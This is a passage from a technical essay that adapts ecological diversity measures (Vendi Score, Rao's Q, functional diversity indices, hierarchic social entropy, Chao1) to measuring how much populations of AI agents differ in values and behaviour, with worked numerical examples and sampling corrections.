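Friedman and Dieng's main argument for their score is that average similarity ignores how features combine. Suppose each answer to a medical dilemma either tells or withholds the truth, and follows either the patient's wishes or the family's. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they agree on both choices, 0.5 if they agree on one and 0 if they agree on neither. In one population, all four combinations are equally common. In another, answers that tell the truth always follow the patient's wishes, and answers that withhold it always follow the family's.

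The average dissimilarity is 0.5 in both populations, and Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 2 for both. The order-1 Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first and 2 for the second. The Vendi Score seems the better choice when a researcher wants to know whether values vary independently. Average similarity more directly measures how closely a second opinion would resemble the first.

*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues, 2025) compares the Vendi Score with average pairwise distance on simulated virus genomes rather than values. In the simulation, five groups of genomes became more varied internally while the average distance between groups stayed the same. The order-1 Vendi Score rose steadily, but the average number of differences between genomes showed only a weak and noisy trend.

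In another simulation, copies of a single genome spread through a varied population. The average number of differences sometimes rose and sometimes fell, while the Vendi Score at very low orders fell consistently. An operator could face a similar situation when one agent gradually replaces many others.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures that use *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, in how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or in how unrelated the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The order-1 Vendi Score did better than average pairwise distance on all three tests. The Vendi Score's average rank correlation with the correct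 order was 0.77, while the best measure, based on a network of the texts, reached 0.88. They did not test Leinster and Cobbold's measure.

The Vendi Score can give strange results when similarities are negative. Many studies use *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Flipping the sign of every number in a list doesn't change the eigenvalues, so two exactly opposed answers have a Vendi Score of 1, the same as two identical answers. In one of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, moving one of three points further from both others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) shows that the score can fall as a distance grows even when all similarities are positive.

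A Vendi Score can be higher than a count of categories, because sorting into categories ignores differences within each one. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) compared the designs of 73 websites built with AI and found an order-2 Vendi Score of 12.0. Sorting the sites into six types, and counting each site that fitted none of them separately, gave an order-2 Hill number of 6.0. The Vendi Score rose to 16.3 when the comparison used only the top of each page.

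### Splitting Q within and between agents

Rao's Q has a convenient property when dissimilarity is a squared distance: the parts within and between agents add up exactly to the total. To see why, give each answer a location *x* in a space of traits. Let *a* be the average location of that agent's answers and *m* the average location of all answers. Then

x − m = (x − a) + (a − m).

Squaring both sides gives the two squared terms and a cross term, 2 × (x − a) × (a − m). The cross term averages to zero, because the values of x − a for any one agent average to zero. What remains is

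pooled variance = average variance within agents + variance between the agents' averages.

Suppose two agents each answer a question twice on a scale from 0 to 1. One gives 0.1 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.9. The variance within each agent is 0.01, the variance between their averages (0.2 and 0.8) is 0.09, and the variance of all four answers together is 0.10.

*An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) shows that Q is twice the variance when dissimilarity is the squared distance. Q equals the variance when dissimilarity is defined as half the squared distance. The split works under either convention, but anyone comparing Q across studies has to check which one each study uses.

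In the study of metaphors by Schaeffer and colleagues, Q was 0.191 within the 15 models and 0.341 for the pooled answers. This leaves 0.150 between models, or 44% of the total. The same calculation gives a between-model share of 36% for metaphors about travel and 52% for metaphors about time, the lowest and highest in the study. These figures are based on embeddings of metaphors and do not directly measure values.

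Schaeffer and colleagues plot a between-model figure of 0.184, which doesn't add up with the other two (0.191 + 0.184 = 0.375, not 0.341). This is because they stretch each model's average location to length 1 before comparing the models, which moves the averages further apart. The plotted figure measures how far the models' average directions differ, regardless of the variety within each model, so it is not a share of the pooled variety.

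The between-agent percentage can be large even when there are few effectively distinct agents. Converting 0.191 and 0.341 to effective numbers gives about 1.24 within a model and 1.52 for the pool. Dividing the second by the first gives a beta of about 1.2, so by this measure the 15 models are equivalent to little more than one distinct model. The numbers are low partly because embeddings place all answers to the same prompt fairly close together.

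Q also measures how far apart answers are, not how many ways they differ. Time was the least varied topic within models by Q, but it ranked among the most varied when Schaeffer and colleagues measured how many directions the variation took.

Reeve and colleagues also built similarity into their versions of alpha, beta and gamma. Suppose one agent always favours honesty and another always favours candour, and the two values have a similarity of 0.8. Alpha is 1 and gamma is 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, so beta is 1.11. If the similarity were ignored, beta would be 2.

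When similarities are included, order 1 is no longer a safe choice for splitting diversity, because beta can fall below 1, which would mean fewer than one distinct agent. In the example of the three positions on telling patients, this happens if one agent divides its answers evenly between the two opposed positions and another always takes the compromise. At order 1, alpha is then 1.41 and gamma is 1.40, so beta is 0.99. At order 2, alpha is 1.33, gamma is 1.38 and beta is 1.03.

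The contradiction does not arise at order 2 if the similarity matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Dissimilarity then behaves like a squared distance, so the exact split applies. If the researcher had rated the compromise 0.8 similar to each opposed position, the matrix would have a negative eigenvalue and beta would be 0.97 even at order 2. Researchers should check the eigenvalues before calculating beta.

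### Where the similarities come from

Leinster and Cobbold admit that there is "no canonical way" to choose the similarities, but argue that diversity depends on which characteristics matter, so a community can be more diverse genetically and less diverse functionally without contradiction. The same is true of values, but a researcher can also use this freedom to choose a matrix that produces a preferred result.

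A similarity scale that never gets close to 0 puts a low limit on the effective number. The study of Vienna's landmarks derived similarity from the number of steps between two landmarks in Wikidata, a public database of linked concepts. Even the least similar landmarks scored 0.20. Every landmark's ordinariness was therefore at least 0.20, so the effective number could not have exceeded 5 even with a thousand landmarks. If all similarities were at least 0.7, the limit would be 1.43.

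**Expert judgement.** Experts can group related values and assign a fixed similarity within each group. The result then depends on the grouping, and researchers disagree about some groupings, such as whether hedonism belongs with stimulation in Schwartz's scheme. With a similarity of 0.5 within groups and 0 across them, a population split evenly between those two values has an effective number of 1.33 if they share a group and 2 if they don't.

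**Survey correlations.** Researchers could instead treat two values as similar if people who endorse one tend to endorse the other. But people who endorse both honesty and kindness may still have to choose between them when the truth would hurt someone. Correlations found among people also may not apply to AI agents. The Mistral model that Libovický tested did not reproduce them, even when its average answers were close to people's.

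Correlations can be negative, so researchers have to convert them to similarities between 0 and 1. If they set negative correlations to 0, four equally common, uncorrelated values have an effective number of 4. If they instead map −1 to 0 and 1 to 1, uncorrelated values get a similarity of 0.5, and the effective number is 1.6.

**Text embeddings** take little compute and need no list of values, but they may capture the wrong kind of similarity. When Su and colleagues used embeddings designed to capture writing style, the diversity measures failed to detect differences in topic. Some results also changed between embedding models meant to capture meaning. A simple check for values is to test whether the embeddings place "tell her the diagnosis" closer to a rewording of the same advice than to "don't tell her the diagnosis".

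A language model can rate how similar the positions in two answers are, but Schaeffer and colleagues call this circular when the answers also come from language models. Models used as judges tend to give higher ratings to text like their own, and their ratings change with the wording of the request. Schaeffer and colleagues instead had a model name the idea in each answer, because a reader can check that label against the text.

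They recommend collecting human judgments of similarity on a sample of answers and testing which automatic measure matches them best. For agents that act, similarity could also be based on how often two positions lead to the same action. This measure would need a correction for chance, since two unrelated positions would agree about half the time when there are only two possible actions.

Whatever the source, a researcher can recalculate the score with several plausible matrices, including one that treats all positions as completely distinct. If population Y is more diverse than population X under all of them, the choice of matrix doesn't affect the ranking. If the ranking changes, the researcher can report the similarity at which it does, such as the 0.22 for kinds of truth-telling, and readers can judge whether the positions are more alike than that.

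## Functional diversity: how agents are spread over value dimensions

If we give each agent trait scores instead of shares of positions, we can compare the agents directly. Suppose we score how each agent gives a patient bad news, from 0 if it always spares the patient distress to 1 if it always tells the whole truth. Each agent is then a point on a line. A second trait turns the line into a plane, and ten traits make a ten-dimensional space. Ecologists do the same with species, using traits such as body size and diet, and call the spread and arrangement of the points *functional diversity*.

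Two invented populations of four equally weighted agents show how much the choice of measure matters. The *polarised* agents score 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the *spread* agents score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

### Ecologists' measures of a cloud of points

Villéger and colleagues (2008) set out measures of three aspects of functional diversity: richness, evenness and divergence. The software package *mFD* (Magneville, Loiseau and colleagues, 2022) calculates 16 indices, including these three.

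*Functional richness* is the volume of the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. With two traits, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. With one trait, richness is the range, which is 1 for both populations. Functional richness does not depend on how the agents are arranged inside the hull or how many users each one serves.

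*Functional evenness* measures how regularly the points are spaced. It uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For N agents of equal weight, we divide each link's length by the total length of the tree and cap the result at 1/(N − 1), the share each link would have if all were equally long. Then

evenness = (sum of capped shares − 1/(N − 1)) ÷ (1 − 1/(N − 1)).

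The spread agents have three links of equal length, so the capped shares add up to 1 and evenness is 1. The polarised agents have links of length 0, 0 and 1. The long link's share of 1 is capped at 1/3, so evenness is 0.

*Functional divergence* measures how far the agents lie towards the edge of the hull. We find the centre of the hull's corners, which is 0.5 for both populations, and the average distance of the agents from it. With equal weights,

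divergence = average distance ÷ (average distance + average deviation from that distance).

The spread agents are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 from the centre. Their average distance is 1/3 and the average deviation from it is 1/6, so divergence is 0.67. The polarised agents are all equally far from the centre and score 1. Four agents at 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 would also score 1, because neither divergence nor evenness depends on scale. A researcher who reports divergence and evenness therefore also needs a measure of how large the differences between agents are.

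*A distance-based framework for measuring functional diversity from multiple traits* (Laliberté and Legendre, 2010) proposes one such measure, *functional dispersion*, which is the agents' average distance from their average position. It is 0.5 for the polarised agents and 0.33 for the spread ones. The weights affect both the average position and the average distance (R Documentation, *fdisp*). If the two agents at 0 served 90% of users, the average position would move to 0.1 and dispersion would fall from 0.5 to 0.18, while functional richness would stay at 1.

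An older measure uses a *dendrogram*, a tree diagram that joins the most similar items first and the least similar last. *Functional diversity (FD), species richness and community composition* (Petchey and Gaston, 2002) defines functional diversity as the total length of the dendrogram's branches. Among the polarised agents, each pair of identical agents joins at a height of 0, and the two pairs join at 1. The tree therefore has two branches of length 1, which gives a functional diversity of 2.

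For the spread agents, the total depends on how we measure the distance between groups. *Single linkage* uses their closest members, *complete linkage* their furthest members, and *average linkage* the mean over all pairs. If we start by joining 0 with 1/3 and 2/3 with 1, the total is 1.33 under single linkage, 2 under average linkage and 2.67 under complete linkage. The spread population can therefore come out less diverse than the polarised one, equally diverse or more diverse. Magneville and colleagues also warn that dendrograms often misrepresent the original distances, placing some species with similar traits far apart on the tree.

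*Functional diversity measures* compared published indices on artificial communities and found that most were highly correlated and measured richness. If several indices rank one population as more diverse than another, they may all be measuring the same thing.

### Measures for artificial agents

Researchers who study artificial agents often use the average distance between pairs. It is closely related to Rao's quadratic entropy, but leaves out comparisons of an agent with itself. Xu and colleagues calculated it from agents' answers to a values survey. They define the distance between two agents as

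√(sum of squared differences between their answers) ÷ √(sum of squared maximum differences).

For instance, if one agent answers two four-point questions with 1 and 4, and another answers them with 2 and 2, their answers differ by 1 and 2. The distance between the agents is √5 ÷ √18, or 0.53. In the invented populations, the average distance over all six pairs of agents is 0.67 for the polarised agents and 0.56 for the spread ones.

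Xu and colleagues also compute an average over only the link lengths in the minimum spanning tree, because many of the other distances add little information. This score is 0.33 for both populations. On a single axis, the link lengths always add up to the range, so the average depends only on the range and the number of agents. With several axes, it also depends on how the agents are arranged.

*System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) develops a measure of the same name, SND, for simulated robots that learn to work together. SND is also an average pairwise distance, but it compares agents' behavior instead of their trait scores. In each situation, a robot has a probability distribution over possible actions. SND compares two robots' distributions by their *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. It averages these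 distances over situations and then over pairs of robots.

Comparing distributions preserves information that average scores lose. If one agent always scores 0.5 and another scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, they have the same average, but their Wasserstein distance is 0.5 because all the probability has to move by half the scale.

*When is Routing Meaningful?* objects that full action distributions aren't directly available for language models. Repeated forced choices can provide estimates, though. If all positions are equally distinct, the ordinary Wasserstein distance between two agents is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. For the three medical agents in the earlier example, it is 0.7 between A and B, 0.7 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C, for an average of 0.67. (Bettini and colleagues use a version based on squared distances, which would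 give different numbers.)

*Hierarchic social entropy* (HSE) measures how agents fall into groups. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, wanted a continuous measure of diversity in robot teams, which researchers had simply been classifying as homogeneous or heterogeneous. Entropy can describe how a team divides into groups, but the groups depend on how similar two robots must be to belong together. Balch therefore calculates the entropy at every threshold *h* and takes the area under the curve:

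HSE = ∫ H(*h*) d*h*, from *h* = 0 upwards,

where H(*h*) is the entropy, in bits, of the groups at threshold *h*.

The polarised agents form two equal groups at every threshold below 1 and one group from 1 upwards. Two equal groups have an entropy of 1 bit, so HSE is 1 × 1 = 1. Under single linkage, the spread agents form four groups until the threshold reaches 1/3, when each agent joins its neighbours and all four become one group. Four equal groups have an entropy of 2 bits, so HSE is 2 × 1/3 = 0.67.

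Balch's own clustering method reverses this ranking. It requires all members of a group to be within *h* of each other, and it lets groups overlap. The spread agents then form three overlapping pairs at thresholds between 1/3 and 2/3 (1.58 bits), and two overlapping groups of three between 2/3 and 1 (1 bit). Their HSE rises to (2 + 1.58 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1.53, while the polarised agents still score 1. Studies that report HSE need to name the clustering method, because it can change which population scores as more diverse.

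| Measure | Polarised agents | Spread agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct positions | 2 | 4 |
| Functional richness | 1 | 1 |
| Functional evenness | 0 | 1 |
| Functional divergence | 1 | 0.67 |
| Functional dispersion | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Dendrogram length | 2 | 1.33, 2 or 2.67 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Average link of the spanning tree | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| HSE, single linkage | 1.00 | 0.67 |
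| HSE, Balch's clustering | 1.00 | 1.53 |

### How the scores change with more agents

SND and HSE respond differently to new agents. Suppose two agents are a distance *x* apart and a third joins at distance *x* from both. HSE rises because there is now another group. SND stays the same because the average distance is still *x*.

Bettini and colleagues confirmed this with simulated robots that each learned to move to a different goal. As the team grew from two robots to eight, HSE rose from 1.51 to 5.21, but SND barely changed, from 1.51 to 1.43. An operator who wants to know whether a new agent differs from the existing ones would learn more from HSE, or from a count of distinct positions. SND is better for comparing how much agents differ from each other in teams of different sizes.

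If *n* agents divide equally into *c* groups, with identical agents in each group and a distance of *x* between groups, then

SND = *x* × *n*(*c* − 1) ÷ (*c*(*n* − 1)).

When agents are split equally between two groups at a distance of 1, SND is 1 for two agents, 0.67 for four and 0.57 for eight. Bettini and colleagues regard this fall as an advantage because it shows that agents have become redundant. It seems less helpful for measuring values, because SND, like normalised beta, falls when an operator runs a second copy of every agent. Rao's quadratic entropy, which also compares each agent with itself, stays at 0.5 for all three sizes.

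### When "more diverse" means "more polarised"

Average pairwise distance favours extremes on a line, as it does in a square. Four agents between 0 and 1 score highest when two are at 0 and two are at 1. A developer could therefore report a move towards two opposed camps as an increase in diversity.

Whether users would benefit depends on how they use the agents. Suppose users' own priorities are distributed evenly from 0 to 1 and each user can choose the closest agent. The average gap between a user and the closest agent is 0.25 in the polarised population and 0.083 in the spread one. Agents at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 would reduce the average gap to 0.063. But their average pairwise distance is only 0.42 and their functional richness is 0.75, both lower than in the spread population.

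The polarised population has advantages too. Two randomly chosen agents disagree more on average, which may help if one is supposed to challenge the other. The population is also less fragile, because each position has two agents. Magneville and colleagues' package calculates *functional vulnerability*, the fraction of groups with only one member. If we treat identical agents as a group, functional vulnerability is 0 for the polarised agents and 1 for the spread ones, so switching off any of the spread agents would remove a position.

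Some tasks require polarisation. Bettini and colleagues simulated a rowing boat with two agents on each side. Pushing forward on one side turns the boat left and pushing forward on the other turns it right, so the boat steers best when the two sides take opposite actions. Actions range from −1 to 1, which puts the two groups at a distance of 2 and gives an ideal SND of 1.33. Agents trained to keep SND at that level earned the highest reward, while targets of 0.5 and 2 gave worse results. The researchers could calculate the ideal amount of diversity from the task, but nobody has a comparable calculation for how far a population of agents should disagree about honesty.

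Single-linkage HSE can give a well-spread population an especially low score. If 100 agents are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, they merge into one group as soon as the threshold reaches 1/99. They cover the whole scale, but their HSE is only 0.07, compared with 1 for two camps of 50 at opposite ends. A low score may therefore mean that the agents are nearly identical or that they form an unbroken range of views.

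A histogram of the scores would distinguish these cases. Plots are harder to read with more than two or three traits, so the researcher can report functional dispersion and evenness together. High dispersion with low evenness suggests opposed camps.

### A test on 112 language models

Huot, Kaisers and Lapata of Google DeepMind applied HSE to language models in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, published in July 2026. They wanted to know whether the models actually differ in a system that sends each query to one of several models. They compared which questions the models answered correctly, so their results concern task scores, not values.

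One of their small examples shows how the calculation works. Model A answers the first and third of three questions correctly, model B only the second, and model C the second and third. The distance between two models is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists of scores, which gives 0.29 for B and C, 0.50 for A and C, and 1 for A and B. Single linkage gives three groups until the threshold reaches 0.29, then two (A alone, and B with C) until it reaches 0.50, when all three merge. Three equal groups have an entropy of 1.58 bits, and a two-to-one split has 0.92 bits, so HSE is 0.29 × 1.58 + 0.21 × 0.92, which comes to 0.654 when calculated with unrounded values.

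Adding an exact copy of C lowers the score to 0.607, because the groups become less even. Repeating the third question lowers it to 0.610. Duplicates can inflate HSE in other cases, although Huot, Kaisers and Lapata take these decreases as confirmation that duplicates don't. Three agents at 0, 1 and 1 have an HSE of 0.92, and a copy of the agent at 0 raises it to 1. In the example with three questions, repeating the first question instead of the third would raise the score from 0.654 to 0.739.

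They then analysed 112 models on about 36,000 questions from ten benchmarks. The whole pool had an HSE of 1.62, roughly what three models would score if they had no correct answers in common. When they built a group by repeatedly adding the model that increased diversity most, the score levelled off after about nine models. In a second dataset, four of 11 models were enough. They conclude that fewer than ten models can recover most of the diversity in a large pool.

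The nine selected models have a slightly higher HSE than the full pool of 112, about 1.68 compared with 1.63. The study reports HSE as a fraction of its maximum, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of models. These fractions are 0.53 for the nine and 0.24 for the full pool, and multiplying each by its maximum gives the scores above. The many similar models in the full pool make the groups uneven, which lowers its score.

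However, the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly fell from 97% in the full pool to 87% among the nine selected models. The selected models were also less accurate individually. A model picked at random for each question was correct 30% of the time, compared with 43% in the full pool. A diversity score rises whether a model succeeds or fails in unusual ways. When the researchers selected for both diversity and accuracy, nine models covered 92% of the questions.

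The same could happen with values: a small group chosen for its diversity score could leave out positions that only a few agents hold.

The study also tested twelve combinations of distance measure and linkage. Real models were less diverse than invented specialists under all twelve, so that finding doesn't depend on the clustering method. However, the invented agents show that the choice of method may well affect comparisons between a polarised population and a spread one.

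### Choosing and scaling the traits

A population can look uniform because the researcher left out the traits on which its agents differ. Asking many questions about one value also gives that value more weight in the distances between agents. Suppose agents P and Q differ by 0.5 on every honesty question and agree on fairness, while P and R differ by 0.5 on every fairness question and agree on honesty. With one question on each value, both pairs are 0.5 apart. With nine questions on honesty and one on fairness, P and Q are 1.5 apart (the square root of 9 × 0.25), while P and R are still 0.5 apart.

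Principal component analysis replaces correlated traits with uncorrelated axes, but keeping all the axes leaves distances unchanged, so it doesn't solve this problem by itself. A simpler remedy is to average the nine honesty questions before calculating distances. Magneville and colleagues' package also lets researchers weight traits so that each function counts equally, however many traits describe it.

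Long answer scales have a similar effect. In Xu and colleagues' formula, complete disagreement adds 3² = 9 to the sum on a four-point question and 9² = 81 on a ten-point question, so one ten-point question can count as much as nine four-point questions. Rescaling every answer to run from 0 to 1 removes this difference.

Researchers also often standardise each trait by dividing it by its standard deviation. If they do this separately for each population, agents at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 end up as far apart as agents at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An update that made the agents more alike would then seem to have had no effect. To compare populations, or one population before and after an update, researchers have to use one fixed scale.

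The convex hull is especially sensitive to outliers. If 99 agents score 0.5 and one scores 1, the range is 0.5, but the average pairwise distance is only 0.01. The agent at 1 has the same effect on the hull whether it serves half of all users or almost none. The hull's volume also shrinks faster with more axes. If the range on every axis falls by 10%, the volume of a box-shaped hull falls by 10% with one axis, 19% with two and 34% with four.

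A hull also needs more agents than axes to have any volume. Three points, for example, can enclose an area but not a volume. Xu and colleagues' main experiments had five agents and 223 questions, so the hull of the agents' answers would have had zero volume however much the agents disagreed. Pairwise distances and the spanning tree don't have this limitation.

A researcher who still wants to use a hull has to reduce the number of axes, to at most four for five agents. Magneville and colleagues recommend checking how closely distances in the reduced space match the original ones, for example by taking the average absolute difference. They also suggest using fewer axes than the best match if this loses little accuracy, because hulls with many axes take a long time to compute. The volume is fragile when there are barely more agents than axes. With five agents and four axes, removing any one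 agent reduces it to zero.

### Stated values and what agents do

In ecology, functional diversity concerns traits that affect how organisms interact with their surroundings. An agent's answers to a values questionnaire may not be traits of this kind. In the study of Reddit dilemmas, models' questionnaire answers were only weakly related to their choices. A population's answers could therefore vary widely while its behavior is almost uniform, or the reverse.

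Balch faced a version of this problem with robots. Observing every robot in every possible situation was impractical, so Balch compared the rules that governed their behaviour. In one example, two robots collect red objects, but one delivers them to a red bin and the other to a blue one. Their rules list an action for each of 16 combinations of sensor readings, and differ in six. But some combinations can never occur, so the number of differing rules doesn't measure how often the robots behave differently.

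Balch states that this approach assumes that differences in the robots' rules go with differences in visible behaviour, and that the robots' bodies are similar enough for their behaviour to depend more on their rules than on their hardware. For AI agents, tools and permissions correspond to hardware. An agent that can order medical tests and one that can only give advice may act differently even if they have the same priorities. To attribute a difference in behaviour to values, a researcher should compare agents that have the same tools and permissions in the same situations.

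The choice of situations can still determine the result. Suppose two agents act identically in 95 of 100 ordinary cases and always disagree in the other five. Their average distance is 0.05 over all 100 cases, but 1 over the five where they disagree. Bettini and colleagues measure distance over situations that arise when the robots perform the task, partly because a robot's behaviour may be meaningless in situations it never encountered in training.

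An average over ordinary situations can make an important difference look small. In another of their simulations, a large robot and a small one, joined by a rod, had to pass through a wall with one large gap and one small gap. The robots needed to act differently only while lining up with the gaps, and SND fell during training as they learned to act alike the rest of the time. But robots that shared a single policy and could not observe their own size never got through.

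Agents can also differ in ways that don't affect their current results. Bettini and colleagues trained two robots to travel together, then added a headwind. Robots with separate policies learned to line up so that one shielded the other. When the wind stopped, they performed no better than robots with a shared policy, but they still behaved differently from each other, as measured by SND. When the wind returned, they reached the maximum reward immediately.

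AI agents that agree on everyday requests may still disagree in a rare emergency where honesty conflicts with a patient's safety. A researcher could report one distance between agents for ordinary cases, weighted by how often each case occurs, and another for rare, high-stakes conflicts.

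## Sampling errors and how to correct them

So far we have treated each agent's shares or trait scores as known. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited number of answers, and the errors don't cancel out. With too few answers, each agent looks more single-minded than it is, which exaggerates the differences between agents. Small samples also miss the rarest positions.

### False beta

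Suppose many identical agents each choose among four positions with equal probability. The true alpha and gamma are both 4, so beta is 1. If a researcher asks each agent only once, every agent shows one position, so alpha comes out as 1 whatever the agents are like. The pooled answers are still spread evenly over four positions, so gamma stays at 4 and beta comes out as 4. The data look the same as data from a population in which each agent always chooses the same position and the agents are split evenly among the four.

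More answers per agent shrink the error. At order 2, alpha is one over the chance that two answers from the same agent match. When we square an agent's observed shares and add them up, we get the chance of a match between two draws from its *n* recorded answers, where the second draw can pick the same answer again. That happens with probability 1/*n*, and an answer always matches itself. Otherwise the draws pick two different answers, which match a quarter of the time. The expected match rate is therefore

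1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × 1/4.

*Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) gives the general version, with the true sum of squared shares in place of 1/4. With two answers per agent, the expected match rate is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Alpha is then 1.6 and beta is 4 ÷ 1.6 = 2.5.

| Answers per agent | Expected match rate | Apparent alpha | Apparent beta |
|---|---|---|---|
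| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 3.08 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.265 | 3.77 | 1.06 |

In a large population, the error multiplies the true beta by 1 + (alpha − 1)/*n*. There is no error when agents always give the same answer (an alpha of 1), but it grows as agents become more erratic. Comparisons between populations can therefore be unfair even when every agent gives the same number of answers. For example, if an update made identical agents more erratic, their measured beta would rise even though they were still identical.

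At order 2, we correct the sampling error by not comparing answers with themselves. If an agent takes a position X times in *n* answers, we add up X × (X − 1) over the positions and divide by *n* × (*n* − 1) to get the corrected match rate. For an agent that takes four positions 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, the squared shares add up to 0.30, which gives a diversity of 3.33. The corrected match rate is 20/90, or about 0.22, which gives a diversity of 4.5.

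The corrected figure is very noisy for a single agent, but the errors average out over many agents if we average the match rates before converting them to a diversity. Write *w* for the average match rate between two answers from the same agent, and *b* for the rate between answers from two different agents. For N agents of equal weight,

beta = *w* ÷ (*w*/N + (1 − 1/N) × *b*).

The four paired agents from the start have a *w* of 1/2 and a *b* of 1/6, so beta is 0.5 ÷ (0.125 + 0.125) = 2, as before. This formula needs at least two answers per agent, because *w* is estimated from pairs of answers by the same agent. In the study of clinical dilemmas, for instance, each physician answered each case once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement on a case came from physicians who would have answered differently on another day.

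### A noise check on a values survey

Trait scores have the same problem, and Xu and colleagues measured its size in their study of multicultural agent systems. In the main experiments, five agents took a values survey, each instructed to answer as a typical member of a different culture. The average distance between agents ranged from 20 to 36 points out of 100, depending on the backbone model. Some of that distance came from chance, because each agent answered each question only once.

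For the check, Xu and colleagues assigned all five agents the same culture, Chinese, and ran them on the same backbone model. Any remaining distance had to come from random variation in the answers. Across nine backbone models it ranged from 4.6 to 15.2 points. (The main text gives the range as 6.98 to 15.21, but the appendix lists lower values.)

Subtracting these points from the main scores would be wrong. Xu and colleagues call them a reference and not an exact correction, since noise may not combine linearly with real differences. Their distance is the square root of a sum of squares, so independent noise and real differences add as squares. If a system scores 25 and its noise is 10, the remainder is about √(25² − 10²) = 22.9, not 15. The largest noise value, 15.2, would lower a score of 36.1 only to 32.8, but would lower a score of 20.4 to 13.7.

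This is still approximate, because agents that play Brazilian respondents may be more or less erratic than agents that play Chinese ones. Having every agent take the survey twice would be better. The researcher could then subtract the average squared distance between an agent's own two runs from the average squared distance between runs by different agents.

The human scores in the study contain much less of this noise because they come from each country's most common answers. Noise therefore raises the agents' scores more than the human scores, so the agents' diversity probably falls further short of human diversity than Xu and colleagues found.

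### Positions that nobody has seen yet

A researcher who uses a fixed list, such as Schwartz's ten values, knows how many positions are possible. When coders build the list from open answers, it may leave out positions that no sampled agent happened to take.

The positions that appear only once indicate how much is missing. Imagine shuffling the answers and looking at the last one. It was new when it arrived only if no other answer shares its position. If f₁ positions appear once in *n* answers, the chance of this is f₁/*n*, which is also a good estimate of the chance that the next answer will be new. *Sample coverage*, the share of the population's answers that belongs to positions already seen, is therefore about

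coverage = 1 − f₁/*n*.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked this out while breaking codes during the Second World War. As Chiu and Chao (2016) recount in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Turing did not publish it himself but let Good publish it.

To estimate how many positions are missing, we also need f₂, the number that appear exactly twice. The *Chao1* estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao derived in 1984, is

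total positions = observed positions + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂).

Suppose 100 answers cover 20 positions, 10 of them seen once and 5 seen twice. Coverage is 1 − 10/100 = 0.90, and the estimated total number of positions is 20 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 30. About ten positions are therefore missing from the sample, and together they account for about a tenth of the answers the agents would give.

In large samples, Chao1 is correct on average if the rare positions are all equally rare. The numbers of them seen zero, one and two times then follow a fixed pattern, so the formula can calculate the number unseen from f₁ and f₂. Positions much rarer than the rest are nearly all unseen and hardly affect f₁ or f₂, so Chao1 is a lower bound. For example, adding a thousand positions that each attract one answer in ten million would leave the estimate at about 30. Coverage doesn't have this weakness, because those positions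 would together make up only 0.01% of answers.

Coding mistakes push Chao1 upward instead. Suppose the other five positions in the example have 16 answers each, and a coder mislabels one answer from each as a separate new position. The data now contain 25 positions, 15 of them seen once, and the estimate rises from 30 to 25 + 225 ÷ 10 = 47.5. The corrected diversity at order 2 rises much less, from 8.2 to 9.3.

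Biologists meet this problem when errors in reading DNA create false species. Chiu and Chao note that, because of these errors, species seen once can make up more than 60% of a sample. They estimate the true number of species seen once from the numbers seen two, three and four times. A simple version of their estimate is 2 × f₂² ÷ (3 × f₃), where f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of species seen twice and three times. If six positions appear twice and three appear three times, we would expect about 2 × 36 ÷ 9 = 8 positions seen once. If the data contain 20, the coder has probably invented some. With agents, a person can also easily reread every answer that stands alone in its category.

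Deleting rare categories is a risky way to correct sampling errors. *PCR Biases Distort Bacterial and Archaeal Community Structure in Pyrosequencing Datasets* tested this on bacteria and found that removing the false species greatly improved Chao1 for even communities but made it severely underestimate uneven ones. *Enhancing diversity analysis by repeatedly rarefying next generation sequencing data* warns that Chao1 becomes invalid if cleaning has removed the species seen once. If no categories are seen once (f₁ = 0), estimated coverage is 1 and Chao1 equals the observed count, however many categories are missing.

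### Which orders a researcher can estimate

We can see how much each order depends on sample size by shrinking a sample and recalculating. Chao and colleagues did this with spiders from a Massachusetts forest where researchers had logged the hemlocks.

| Order q | 252 spiders | 168 spiders (expected) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 31.71 | 14% |
| 1 | 14.42 | 13.83 | 4% |
| 2 | 6.76 | 6.68 | 1% |

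Diversity of order 2 is the easiest to estimate. The estimate has almost no bias once we leave out self-comparisons, and Chao and colleagues consider it safe to extrapolate to an unlimited sample.

At order 1, the entropy of observed shares is too low by about (S − 1) ÷ 2*n*, where S is the true number of positions and the entropy uses natural logarithms. For the identical agents with four positions and ten answers each, alpha comes out as 3.37 instead of 4, and beta as 1.19 instead of 1. On a fixed list where agents take every position, a researcher can add the missing entropy back. On an open list S is unknown, so Chao and colleagues use a longer formula that relies on how many positions were seen once and how many twice. The formula was nearly unbiased in simulations, but coding errors distort those counts most.

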